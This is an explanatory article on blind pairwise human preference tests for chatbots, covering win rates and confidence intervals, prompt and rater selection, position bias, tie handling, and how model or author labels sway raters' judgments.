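# Pairwise human preference tests for comparing chatbots

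## What is a pairwise preference test, and what does a win rate mean?

In a pairwise preference test, a person reads two chatbots' answers to the same question and picks the better one. Many such choices show which chatbot people prefer, and by how much. Companies, researchers and curious users run these tests because many of the things people ask chatbots for, such as a tactful letter of complaint, have no single correct answer.

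Both chatbots receive the same question or instruction, called the prompt, and a person called the rater compares their answers. A model is the trained program that writes a chatbot's answers. One chatbot often offers several models, so strictly speaking the test compares models.

### One comparison from start to finish

The best-known public version is Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers opened in April 2023 and that is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a comparison works there. The rater writes their own prompt on any subject, such as a request to explain the phases of the moon to a ten-year-old. The site picks two models, sends them the prompt and shows their answers side by side without names. The rater then votes for one of the answers. A rater who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models until one seems better,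 or may press "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

The record of this comparison contains the prompt, the two answers, the names of the models and the vote. It doesn't include how much better the winner was or why the rater chose it.

The same procedure works for things other than text. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 comparisons from Arena's coding section, where users ask two anonymous models to build a website, try both results and vote for the one they prefer.

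### Why raters compare answers and do not score them

Raters do not share a scale, so scores out of five are hard to compare between raters, even though scoring each answer looks simpler than choosing between two and seems to carry more information. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of ones and fives ran from 10% for one rater to 81% for another. A four from a rater who seldom gives extreme scores means something different from a four from one who usually does. One person's scale can also drift during a session because, as *Adaptive comparison matrix* points out, raters have to start scoring before they know how good or bad the items will get. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons, which need no common standard, because they could not hold a crowd of strangers to one.

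Comparing can also be quicker than rating. Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Why rate when you could compare?*, showed people photographs of 82 men and had them judge physical strength, once on a seven-point scale and once by choosing the stronger of two men. The two methods put the men in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.95. Raters responded about two-thirds faster when comparing, and comparisons from half of the raters gave results very close to scores from all of them. The time difference was smaller in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), where raters judging computer-generated gestures took 25 seconds per comparison and 31 per rating, and agreed with each other more when comparing. Neither experiment involved chatbot answers, and a rater who compares two long answers has twice as much to read as one who scores a single answer.

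Pairwise comparison also has drawbacks. The winner of a vote may be the less bad of two poor answers, which is why Arena has a "both are bad" button. Seeing two answers together can also lead raters to give weight to small differences in tone or style that would hardly matter in either answer alone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports this effect in experiments with AI models as judges, so its results suggest a risk for human raters but don't measure it.

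### From lifted weights to chatbots

The method is much older than computers. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ernst Weber had people compare pairs of weights and pairs of lines. Gustav Fechner built on this work in *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860). Some historians date scientific psychology from that book, as Wozniak (1999) notes in *Introduction to Elemente der Psychophysik*. One of Fechner's techniques, the "method of right and wrong cases", relies on the fact that when two weights are nearly equal, the same person will sometimes judge the first heavier and sometimes the second (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011, *The Fechnerian Idea*). A single judgment of a close pair therefore means little, and the useful information is the proportion of judgments that go one way.

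Weights have a true order that a pair of scales can settle. Handwriting does not, and in 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, extended the reasoning to handwriting and children's drawings. Thurstone supposed that each time a person looks at a specimen, the excellence they see in it wobbles around a typical value. The specimen that seems better at that moment wins the comparison. If two specimens have typical values far apart relative to the wobble, the better one wins nearly always; if the values are close, it wins only a little more than half the time. In the simplest version, where the wobbles are independent and of equal size, the formula is

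S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, in units of the wobble's standard deviation (its usual size), and x₁₂ is the point on the standard bell curve that has the observed proportion of judgments below it. When 75% of judgments favor the first specimen, x₁₂ is 0.67 and the distance is 0.95, about the size of the wobble itself. When 56% favor it, x₁₂ is 0.15 and the distance is only 0.21, about a fifth of the ordinary fluctuation in how one person sees one specimen. Thurstone's later paper *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* describes how a real difference that small produces only a slight majority for the better specimen.

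The next step came from food tasting. In *Paired Comparisons*, Ralph Bradley (1982) recalled coming to the subject through tests of taste and smell, where tasters get tired and find it easier to judge a few samples at a time. In 1952, he and Milton Terry published the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise results into one score per item. Public chatbot leaderboards still use it. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929.

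Researchers were comparing chatbots in pairs before ChatGPT existed. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) uses a 2019 method called Acute-Eval, in which raters read two whole conversations and answer questions such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the pairwise comparison of large language models' answers to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022 and which was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Chatbot Arena later let anyone vote online, and by January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people.

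### Three sources of chance in every vote

A rater's vote for model A over model B could have gone the other way for three separate reasons, even with the same two models.

One source of variation in a win rate is the choice of prompts, since A might be stronger on moon phases and weaker on tax law. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example from graded tests. Of 100 true-or-false questions, A gets 50 right and B gets 52. Another equally good set of 100 questions would typically change A's score by about five, so B's lead of two is no sign of greater ability. This holds even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question.

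Chance also enters through the model's answer, which can change each time the same prompt is sent. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random, so sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different texts. One may contain a blunder that the other lacks. Answers can still vary when the random draw is switched off. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main remaining cause is how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. Occasionally this changes which token ranks highest, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *the hidden math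 bug that makes ai unpredictable* describes the company's test on a large open model, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of processors also affect the output.

Wang found that on graded tests, when two models answered the same questions, variation in each model's answers to the same question usually added more noise to the comparison than the selection of questions did.

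The result also depends on who is judging. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two researchers who judged the same pairs of answers chose the same winner in 69.6% of them. Random choices would have matched about half the time. How much raters disagree depends on the pair. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI responses in dementia care, most raters picked the same response when one model was clearly stronger, but on a close pairing their written reasons revealed different priorities. This kind of disagreement would remain even if the raters were more careful.

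Adding up judges' votes can hide disagreement between them, as in an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work that Bradley retells. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second preferred it in 7 of 10. With both judges' votes combined, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons each, which looks like indifference. But Bradley's analysis found that the judges had clear, differing preferences. As Thurstone stressed, even a single judge will not always give the same verdict on the same pair, so a result depends on the judge's state at the time as well as on who the judge is.

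### Win rate, decisive votes and preference margin

A decisive vote is a vote for one of the two answers rather than a tie. The win rate of model A against model B is A's share of the decisive votes, and the preference margin is the win rate minus one half. If raters cast 56 votes for A, 44 for B and 50 for a tie, A wins 56 of the 100 decisive votes, so its win rate is 56% and its preference margin is 0.06.

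Ties made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in the three Arena datasets that Tang and colleagues studied. In the example, A's win rate is 56% with ties excluded, but only 37% of all 150 votes went to A. Some analysts count a tie as half a win for each side, which gives A a win rate of 54%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties and presents this as the best case for detecting a difference, since decisive votes carry the most information per vote about which model people prefer. However, Tang and colleagues found that ties were over a third more likely on very easy prompts and on highly objective ones, while closeness in the two models' ratings hardly predicted ties. Excluding ties therefore gives somewhat more weight to harder prompts and to those where the answer is a matter of taste.

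The 56% in the example is an observed win rate, calculated from one set of votes. The true win rate is the value that the observed rate would approach as more and more votes were collected under the same conditions. It averages over all three sources of chance, so different situations can produce the same true win rate. A true win rate of 60% could mean that every rater leans slightly toward A, that 60% of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or that A always wins on 60% of the prompts and always loses on the others.

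### What a coin can teach about votes

If each vote comes from a new prompt, new answers and a new rater, decisive votes behave like tosses of a coin that may be weighted. Heads represents a vote for A, and a fair coin represents raters with no overall preference. The comparison is less accurate when the same raters or prompts recur. For example, 56 votes for A out of 100 decisive votes would correspond to 56 heads in 100 tosses.

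A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a result at least this lopsided, with 56 or more heads or 56 or more tails, about 27% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if raters had no overall preference. By convention, many researchers want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim a difference, and 0.27 is far above that. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, because the calculation assumes a fair coin from the start. And "no overall preference" does not mean that every rater is indifferent, as the pork judges show.

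A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value because it gives the range of true win rates that are compatible with the votes. For 56 heads in 100 tosses, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 66%. If someone repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval here includes 50%, so the coin may be fair, but it also includes 60%, so the p-value of 0.27 doesn't prove that the coin is fair.

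Power is the probability that a test with a given number of votes detects a preference of a given size. Suppose the coin is weighted to land heads 56% of the time. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 61 heads or at most 39 in 100 tosses. This coin produces such a result only about 18% of the time, so a test with 100 decisive votes has about an 18% chance of detecting a preference margin of 0.06. With 1,000 decisive votes, the power is above 95%.

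### A win rate belongs to its conditions

More votes narrow the interval around the true win rate, but that rate holds only for the conditions of the test. For example, the Arena web-development dataset in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* covers only working sites built with React, a common programming toolkit for web pages. It leaves out ties and keeps only votes from users who spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites. A win rate from these votes is poor evidence about which chatbot writes better essays, and it may not hold for a developer who spends a week with the code.

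A win rate can also depend on the models' settings and the date of the test. The same model can write differently when an operator gives it standing instructions or lets it reason for longer before it answers, and companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. A full statement of a result would be that model A won 56% of decisive votes against model B on these prompts, with these raters, at these settings, in November 2026. If any of these conditions changes, the true win rate may change too, so two careful tests of the same two models can have different winners even when both count the votes correctly.

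## How is a blind side-by-side test set up?

A side-by-side test is blind when the rater doesn't know which model wrote which answer. The tester makes most of the important decisions before anyone votes. Suppose a housing office wants a chatbot to draft replies to tenants' emails and has narrowed the choice to two.

### The question and the uses it covers

The people running the test first have to decide what raters will judge. If raters are asked only "Which is better?", each picks their own standard, and a different question can produce a different winner. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) had three people rank models' summaries of 100 news articles under several instructions. On general preference, GPT-4 beat a smaller model, StableLM, on 79% of the articles. When raters had to say which summary best captured the main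 details, StableLM won a clear majority. In a much smaller reversal, StableLM beat another model, FlanT5, on 54% of articles on general preference, but on only 47% when raters imagined that they were monitoring world news. With 100 articles, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

When raters judge one specific quality, the prompts also need to bring it out. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) let people chat with two anonymous models on any topic and then asked five questions about them. Only 10% of votes on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of votes on trust, ethics and safety, probably because ordinary chats about cooking or sports seldom test a model's safety. In *HAL* (2026), raters chose which of two chatbots felt more human, which may not be the one people would rather use.

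The office doesn't need a vote on facts someone can look up, such as whether a draft gives the right rent. NVIDIA's *Arena*, the manual for an in-house blind voting tool, recommends votes for subjective matters, such as which of two captions reads better.

The office should also write down which emails the result should cover. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from programmers who chose between two suggested pieces of code while they worked. When the researchers compared votes on website and server code with votes on algorithm problems, 28 of a possible 90 win rates changed by more than about 17 percentage points. Only 6 changed that much when they compared Python with other languages. Each pair of models had only a few hundred votes, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Still, a test on algorithm problems looks like a poor guide to website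 and server code, while a test in Python may carry over fairly well to other languages.

### Prompts from real use and prompts written for the test

The office's own records are the best source of prompts. The office could draw 200 of last year's emails at random before anyone has seen the models' answers. A tester who makes up prompts while trying out the models will tend to keep the ones that gave striking results, often without noticing. A random draw also includes the dull emails, which may be most of the work.

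Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that runs inside people's ordinary chats. The company's chat application sometimes offers users a comparison between the current model and another model whose identity is hidden. Users can decline only before the answers appear, so the answers can't affect their decision to take part. Coding made up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning tasks 4.0%, far smaller shares than they would have had in a test built from hard puzzles.

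Tests like this one use open prompts, which are whatever users bring. A curated test uses a fixed set of chosen prompts, so every model faces the same ones and several raters can judge each. MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat models, is an example. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee compared the two approaches on the same pairs of models, measuring how much one model's share of the votes varied from prompt to prompt. The median variance was 0.102 in Chatbot Arena and 0.066 in MT-Bench, and for a typical pair of models Arena's variance was about 1.5 times as high. A test with less variation between prompts should need fewer votes.

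Part of that difference may come from the method. Arena prompts rarely repeat, so nearly every prompt has a single vote and a share of either 0 or 1. Disagreement between raters then looks like variation between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, so Lee could separate the two, and found a within-prompt variance of 0.015. Adding it back raises MT-Bench's variance to about 0.081, which makes Arena's only about 1.3 times as high. Preference margins in Lee's tables were also no larger with curated prompts. The median margin was 0.285 in MT-Bench and 0.321 in Arena, although the two sets contained different pairs of models. Curation therefore probably saves fewer votes than the factor of 1.5 suggests.

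A curated set also covers fewer kinds of request, so a win on MT-Bench is weak evidence of how a model handles the kinds it leaves out. Lee recommends open prompts for predicting how a model will do in actual use, and curated ones for ranking models on a small budget. The housing office can combine the two by drawing emails at random and using the same set for every model it tests.

Lee proves that when the difference between the models is spread over many kinds of prompt, no plan for dividing up the votes does substantially better than giving each kind a share that matches how common it is. Concentrating votes on the kinds where the models differ most therefore doesn't help much.

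Prompts written for a test don't always change the outcome. In its follow-up post *SEAL Showdown*, Scale AI investigated why users of its chat application had ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 so low. It asked people to write prompts that would bring out differences between GPT-5 and twelve other models, and GPT-5 still lost to eleven of them.

### Models and settings

A model name can refer to several models, or to one that changes during the test. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined a log of Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that 23 of the 129 model names in it could refer to a changing model, for example because the company redirected the name to newer versions. Many companies also offer dated versions that they promise not to change. Testers should use these where possible and record the date.

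The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers also matters. In the follow-up post, Scale AI ranked 22 models and variants after adjusting for length, formatting and speed. GPT-5 came 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high, while GPT-5 Chat, a version tuned for chat, shared first place. Without the adjustment, the three effort levels came 18th, 18th and 20th. A result for GPT-5 therefore means little unless the report gives the variant and the effort level.

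The system prompt, a chatbot's standing instructions, can affect the result by changing the layout of answers. Scale AI showed raters the raw output of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which often lacked headings and lists because nobody had asked for them. After an adjustment for formatting, both models' scores rose, and o3 moved from ninth place to fifth. The office should give both chatbots the instructions it plans to use in practice. It should also fix whether they can search the web, how long answers may be, and the sampling settings, which control how random the word choice is.

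Each model then writes one answer per prompt. If the tester asks for a new answer whenever one model's first attempt is weak, that model gets an extra chance. Adding prompts is usually more useful than collecting more answers to the same ones, because each new prompt also tests the models on new material.

Speed can influence votes too. Chi and colleagues showed neither suggestion until both were ready. Petrova and colleagues displayed both answers as the models wrote them, so raters could see which was faster. Scale AI did the same and found that answers that took longer to load did better. Users may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thought, but the company warns that something else about those answers could explain the pattern. The office can avoid the problem by collecting all the answers beforehand and measuring speed separately.

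### Hidden names and shuffled sides

Raters see the answers under neutral labels such as "Model A" and "Model B", because a familiar name can sway a vote. A script, or a colleague who doesn't vote, keeps the record of which model is which. When Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, users could keep chatting after the site revealed the models' names, but Arena counted only votes cast before the reveal.

Many raters also favor the answer they see first. For *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (2023), Liu, Lange and colleagues showed paid raters pairs of chatbot replies in random order. On average, raters selected the first reply 55% of the time and the second 49%, which adds up to more than 100% because some ballots allowed them to select both. The bias was far stronger in Copilot Arena, which shows one suggestion above the other and where users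 accepted the top one 86% of the time. Accepting the top suggestion took one key and the bottom one took two, but users spent a median of six seconds before accepting the top one, so Chi and colleagues doubt they were pressing the key automatically.

Suppose model A's true win rate against model B is 56%, but one vote in five goes to the left-hand answer whatever it contains. If A is always on the left, it gets all of those votes and 56% of the rest, about 65% in total. If A is always on the right, it gets about 45%, and B looks like the better model. If A is on the left in half of the pairs, the votes based on position split evenly and A gets about 55%.

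With the sides shuffled, the right model therefore still wins here, but the preference margin shrinks from 0.06 to 0.048 because a fifth of the votes contain no information about the models. The margin can shrink much more. If habit alone explained the 86% in Copilot Arena, a true win rate of 60% would be measured as about 53%.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by keeping only the Copilot Arena votes for the second suggestion, since users who accepted it had probably looked at both. In the example with one habitual vote in five, this rule would recover the full 56% but use only 40% of the votes.

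The tester should randomize the left-right order of each pair separately. If one model's answers are always on the left, raters may notice that the left-hand answers always have bullet points and start judging the model instead of the answer. Tossing a coin for each pair can give an uneven split in a small test. With 50 pairs, a split of 30 to 20 or worse happens about one time in five. Shuffling 25 "left" cards with 25 "right" cards and drawing one for each pair guarantees an even split. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), in which people scored answers from ten models, balances positions with a Latin square, a grid that puts every model in every position equally often.

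### Raters

The raters should resemble the people whose preferences matter. For the housing office, tenants can judge whether a reply sounds respectful, while staff know whether it follows the rules.

Actual users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but they may not be typical of other people. About 89% of the raters in Scale AI's test had a college degree, and their median age was 31. With crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, the tester can choose the mix of raters. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and made sure they had enough people of different ages, ethnic groups and political views. Age made the most difference, so a test with only young raters could have picked the wrong chatbot for older people. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked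 first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

Experts can catch mistakes that other raters would miss, but they are expensive, so most tests have only a few. *G-Long* (2026), a study of chatbots with long-term memory, used three graduate researchers in language technology who had not seen either system's output before. With so few raters, one person's taste can strongly affect the result.

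### The ballot

*G-Long* used the simplest format, a forced choice, in which raters must pick one of the two answers. Every comparison then produces a vote for one answer, but raters who see no difference may just pick the first.

Liu and colleagues compared this forced-choice ballot with others that let raters select both replies or neither. They tested three pairs of small language models that are now long out of date. The stronger model received 61–62% of the forced choices. Their figures imply that on the other ballots it received only 53–58% of the votes that went to a single reply. Forced choice may exaggerate a small difference because raters who slightly prefer one reply, but would otherwise have selected both, must choose one. But each pair received only about 200 forced choices, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

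A tie button lets raters say they have no preference, but a tie doesn't always mean that the models are equally good. Ties are more common on very easy prompts. Tang and colleagues point out that Arena-style rating systems still move the two models' ratings closer together after a tie.

It helps to split the tie button into "both good" and "both bad", as Scale AI does. If one chatbot wins 60% of decisive votes but 40% of all votes are "both bad", the office may not want either chatbot.

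Raters' standard for voting "both bad" can shift over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The researchers found the same trend when they followed individual voters and when they allowed for harder prompts. Meanwhile, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed at about two-thirds throughout 2024. People seem to have become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. For a tester comparing "both bad" votes from different months, including the same old, unchanged pair of models each time would show how far the raters' standard has moved.

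A graded ballot runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It records how strong a preference is, but the grades depend on how each rater uses the scale, as with a score out of five. The tester can base the main result on the direction of each vote and treat the grades as extra detail.

### Attention checks and repeated pairs

Some raters click without reading. A test can catch them by including a few pairs in which one answer is obviously wrong, such as a reply to a different tenant's email. Liu and colleagues removed conversations in which the rater always chose the same position or typed almost nothing. They also removed the opening turns, which were mostly greetings. In total, they removed 32% of the data. Petrova and colleagues used an AI model to detect one-word or copied messages during the chats and warn participants. Participants had to leave the study after three warnings,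 which happened to fewer than 1.6% of them.

Raters also get tired, so some studies limit how much each person judges. *MASCOT* (2026), a study of AI companions, gave each rater only ten conversations. *Response drift across frontier large language models* limited raters to 60 judgments per session. It also required them to agree with experts on at least 80% of practice items before they could start. That requirement makes sense when raters check answers against a known correct one, but in a preference test it could exclude people whose preferences differ from the experts'.

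To measure how consistent raters are, the tester shows some pairs a second time, much later and with the sides swapped. A consistent rater picks the same answer again, while a rater with a strong side habit picks the same side. Someone who chooses at random will pick the same answer about half the time, so a few repeats aren't enough to judge one person's consistency. But 200 repeats across a group give a fair estimate of the group's consistency. Only the first vote on each pair should count toward the win rate.

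### The plan for the count

Before the first vote, the tester should write down how many votes to collect, how to treat ties, which raters to exclude and which statistical test to use. Otherwise the tester can easily stop while their favorite is ahead, or find reasons to drop raters who preferred the other model. Either can produce a false winner.

Before running most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues calculated that they needed 196 comparisons with forced choice, but 667 with the ballots that allowed "both" or "neither". *MASCOT* used a two-sided exact binomial test, the coin calculation described earlier, to compare its votes with an even split. It had 200 votes, two on each of 100 comparisons, and two votes on the same comparison may provide less information than votes on two different ones.

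A short trial run is worthwhile because it can reveal broken formatting or a confusing question. The tester should fix any problems and leave the trial votes out of the final count.

### Single answers and live chats

The housing office has so far planned a static test, in which raters judge answers the models wrote beforehand. Static tests are cheap and let many people judge the same text. They can also include earlier conversation. *G-Long* gave raters the record of four past chat sessions and two possible replies for the fifth. But raters can't ask a follow-up question or see how a chatbot responds to a correction.

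A side-by-side test can use live chats, but the two conversations soon diverge. If one chatbot asks which apartment has the leak and the other writes a full reply at once, the rater will naturally send each a different next message. By the end, the rater is comparing different conversations, one of which may have been easier for the chatbot.

Petrova and colleagues prevented this by sending every message to both models, with at least three messages per chat. This keeps the user's side of both conversations identical, but a message may make sense in only one of them. For example, "Apartment 12" may answer a question that only the first chatbot asked.

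Another solution is to vote after every turn and continue both conversations from the winning reply. Both models then always respond to the same history, although one may have written more of it. Liu and colleagues found no consistent sign that winning one turn helped a model win the next. Scale AI also continues from the winning reply, and its analysis accounts for any advantage the user's current model might have.

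A static test is enough for a chatbot that drafts email replies, but a tutoring chatbot needs a live test because much of its value depends on how it responds to a student's mistakes.

### Can raters tell the chatbots apart?

A win rate near 50% can mean that raters see no difference between the chatbots, or that they have clear but opposite preferences, as the pork judges did. A discrimination test can separate these cases because it measures whether people can tell two things apart rather than which one they prefer.

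In an ABX test, common in audio research, a person hears sample A, sample B and then a sample X that is the same as one of them, and has to say which one. A guess is right half the time. In a triangle test, common in food research, a person gets three samples, two of them the same, and has to find the odd one out. A guess is right a third of the time.

The method needs a small change for chatbots, because a model usually writes two different answers to the same prompt. In a triangle test, the tester could show two separate answers from model A and one from model B, and reverse the roles in half of the trials. Raters can then do better than chance only if the two models' answers differ in some way that two answers from the same model don't. In 30 independent trials, raters who guessed would be right about 10 times. Fifteen or more correct choices would be fairly good evidence that raters can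 tell the models apart, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.04.

In an ABX test, the tester could show raters several labeled answers from each model and then ask which model wrote a new one. This also checks whether the blinding works, because raters who recognize a model's style may vote as if they had seen its name.

People who can tell two chatbots apart may still have no preference. For example, they might always notice that one uses bullet points but not care. If they can't tell the chatbots apart in a large test, they are unlikely to have a strong preference, but a small test may miss a real difference. If the office is considering a cheaper version of the same chatbot and staff can't distinguish the two versions' drafts, the cheaper one may be good enough, provided that someone has also checked the facts, since raters can easily overlook a wrong rent figure in a well-written reply.

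## How much does knowing the model's name change the verdict?

People judge the same text differently when its label changes. In two experiments where people chose between pairs of texts, labeling the texts as written by a person or an AI shifted the result by about 6 to more than 20 percentage points. Even a 6-point shift could turn a 56% win rate into an even split. No published experiment seems to have put one chatbot's name on another chatbot's answers and asked people to vote, so the effect of model names is still unknown.

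### The same passages with true, false and no labels

Haverals and Martin ran the more careful of the two experiments for *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026). They took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people each read five pairs of passages and picked the passage from each pair that better matched the intended style, which gave 2,780 choices.

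The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first saw only the letters "A" and "B". The second saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The third saw those labels swapped.

| Labels | Share of choices for the GPT-4 passage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 52.1–58.5% |
| True | 47.8% | 44.6–51.0% |
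| Reversed | 61.5% | 58.4–64.6% |

Without labels, GPT-4 had a small but clear lead. The lead disappeared when readers saw true labels and grew when the labels were reversed. All three groups read the same passages, so the 13.7-point gap between true and reversed labels must come from the labels, though chance could account for a few points.

Some of the effect may come from Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin also tested the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", though only with AI models as judges, and found a similar effect.

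The result was different for the lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter. GPT-4's attempt was supposed to avoid the letter e but contained nine of them. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose it. When it was labeled as Queneau's, only 6 of 33 did. Chance could produce a gap of that size between such small groups, but the false label clearly didn't lead most people to choose a passage that broke a simple rule. Labels probably matter less when raters can check the answer, so in the housing office, a famous name is more likely to help a draft with an awkward tone than one that states the wrong rent.

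The other experiment found larger effects with simpler labels. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) paired texts by people with texts by three AI models and collected 16,200 judgments from online workers. In one task, workers chose the more readable of two paragraphs, a Wikipedia introduction and an AI's rewording of it. They chose the human version 48.8% of the time without labels, 64.8% with true labels and 31.6% with wrong labels. The gap between true and wrong labels was 37 points for news summaries and 32 points for persuasive paragraphs.

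Raters may use a label as a substitute for careful reading. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. These comments scored 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. People who saw "written by human" or "written by human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, in a study that took most people 26 minutes. The human label seems to have made people less careful, while the AI label did little harm.

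A label can also change people's opinion of a text without changing the text's effect on them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 points on average, and telling people that an AI had written them didn't weaken the effect. Labels seem to affect opinions of quality more. In the field experiment *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025), people tended to prefer AI answers to popular questions, but less so when they knew the source. A preference test records opinions of quality, so this kind of label effect can influence its results.

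### Star ratings, version names and imaginary help

In a comparison of two chatbots, both answers come from an AI, and the names add a reputation for being strong or weak. A few experiments have varied that reputation directly.

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, let people choose between two chatbots, one labelled with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and both had the same invented name to keep real brands out of the experiment. The main analysis covers 173 people who also saw that the five-star chatbot had a poor energy grade (F) and the three-star one had a good grade (B). The 105 people who chose five stars reported a median satisfaction of 6.00 and a median perceived quality of 5.33, compared with 5.33 and 5.00 for the 68 who chose three. The paper's test statistics imply that a random person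 from the five-star group was more satisfied than a random person from the three-star group about 63% of the time, with ties counted as half.

However, these people picked their own label. Someone who gives up two stars to save energy may differ from other users in ways that also affect satisfaction, and the energy grade may have influenced their opinion. A second group saw only the stars, but nine of its 192 members chose the three-star chatbot, too few for a useful comparison.

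Random assignment solves the problem of self-selection. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. An introductory page showed the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For two-thirds of the participants, the page instead described an older or newer model from the same company. Someone about to use GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

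Before using their model, people given a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people given an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. After everyone had done three tasks with their model, both groups' ratings moved toward the truth, and the gap narrowed but didn't close. The remaining gap is a stronger result than it may seem, because the people who thought more highly of their model were, on average, using a worse one. This is because the best models couldn't be described as better than they were, nor the weakest as worse. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the description had no significant effect on it.

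The description did affect how people wrote to the model. When inventing funny acronyms, people who believed they had a strong model sent more, shorter messages, while those who believed they had a weak one wrote longer messages and worked with it more like a partner. A visible name could therefore distort a live test before anyone votes, because people would write differently to the two chatbots. The acronym task was both the most open-ended and the last, so it is unclear whether the effect depends on the type of task or builds up over a session.

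People can perceive benefits from an AI that doesn't exist. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told some participants that an AI would adapt word puzzles to them, although nothing adapted. This raised expectations in both experiments, which had 369 and 100 people. In the smaller one, people also rated their own performance more highly afterward, though their error rates didn't differ significantly.

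### What is missing is a swap of brand names

Morabito and colleagues came closest to testing how chatbot names affect ratings, but each person used and rated only one model. The page also showed scores next to the name, and no OpenAI model was labeled as an Anthropic one.

In *Brand Awareness and the Evaluation of Search Results*, 32 people rated identical results under four search engine brands, and the best-rated brand scored 25% higher than the worst. The study was small and didn't test chatbots, but it shows that a brand alone can produce a ranking.

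*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the same texts, with AI models as the judges. In one comparison, the score for Claude's texts fell from 60% when labeled Claude to 18% when labeled Gemini. This is weak evidence about people, because AI judges reacted to labels about two and a half times as strongly as people did in the Queneau experiment but barely reacted to them in the study of fallacies.

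In *AIQXL-1* (2023), Pulse Labs, a company that tests products with users, reported that people who had rated GPT-4 highly under its own name preferred answers from Google's Bard by 36% to 11% in a blind comparison. This result doesn't establish a brand effect, because nobody saw the same answer under two names. The participants had first rated GPT-4 by itself, and a person can think highly of GPT-4 and still like Bard's answer better.

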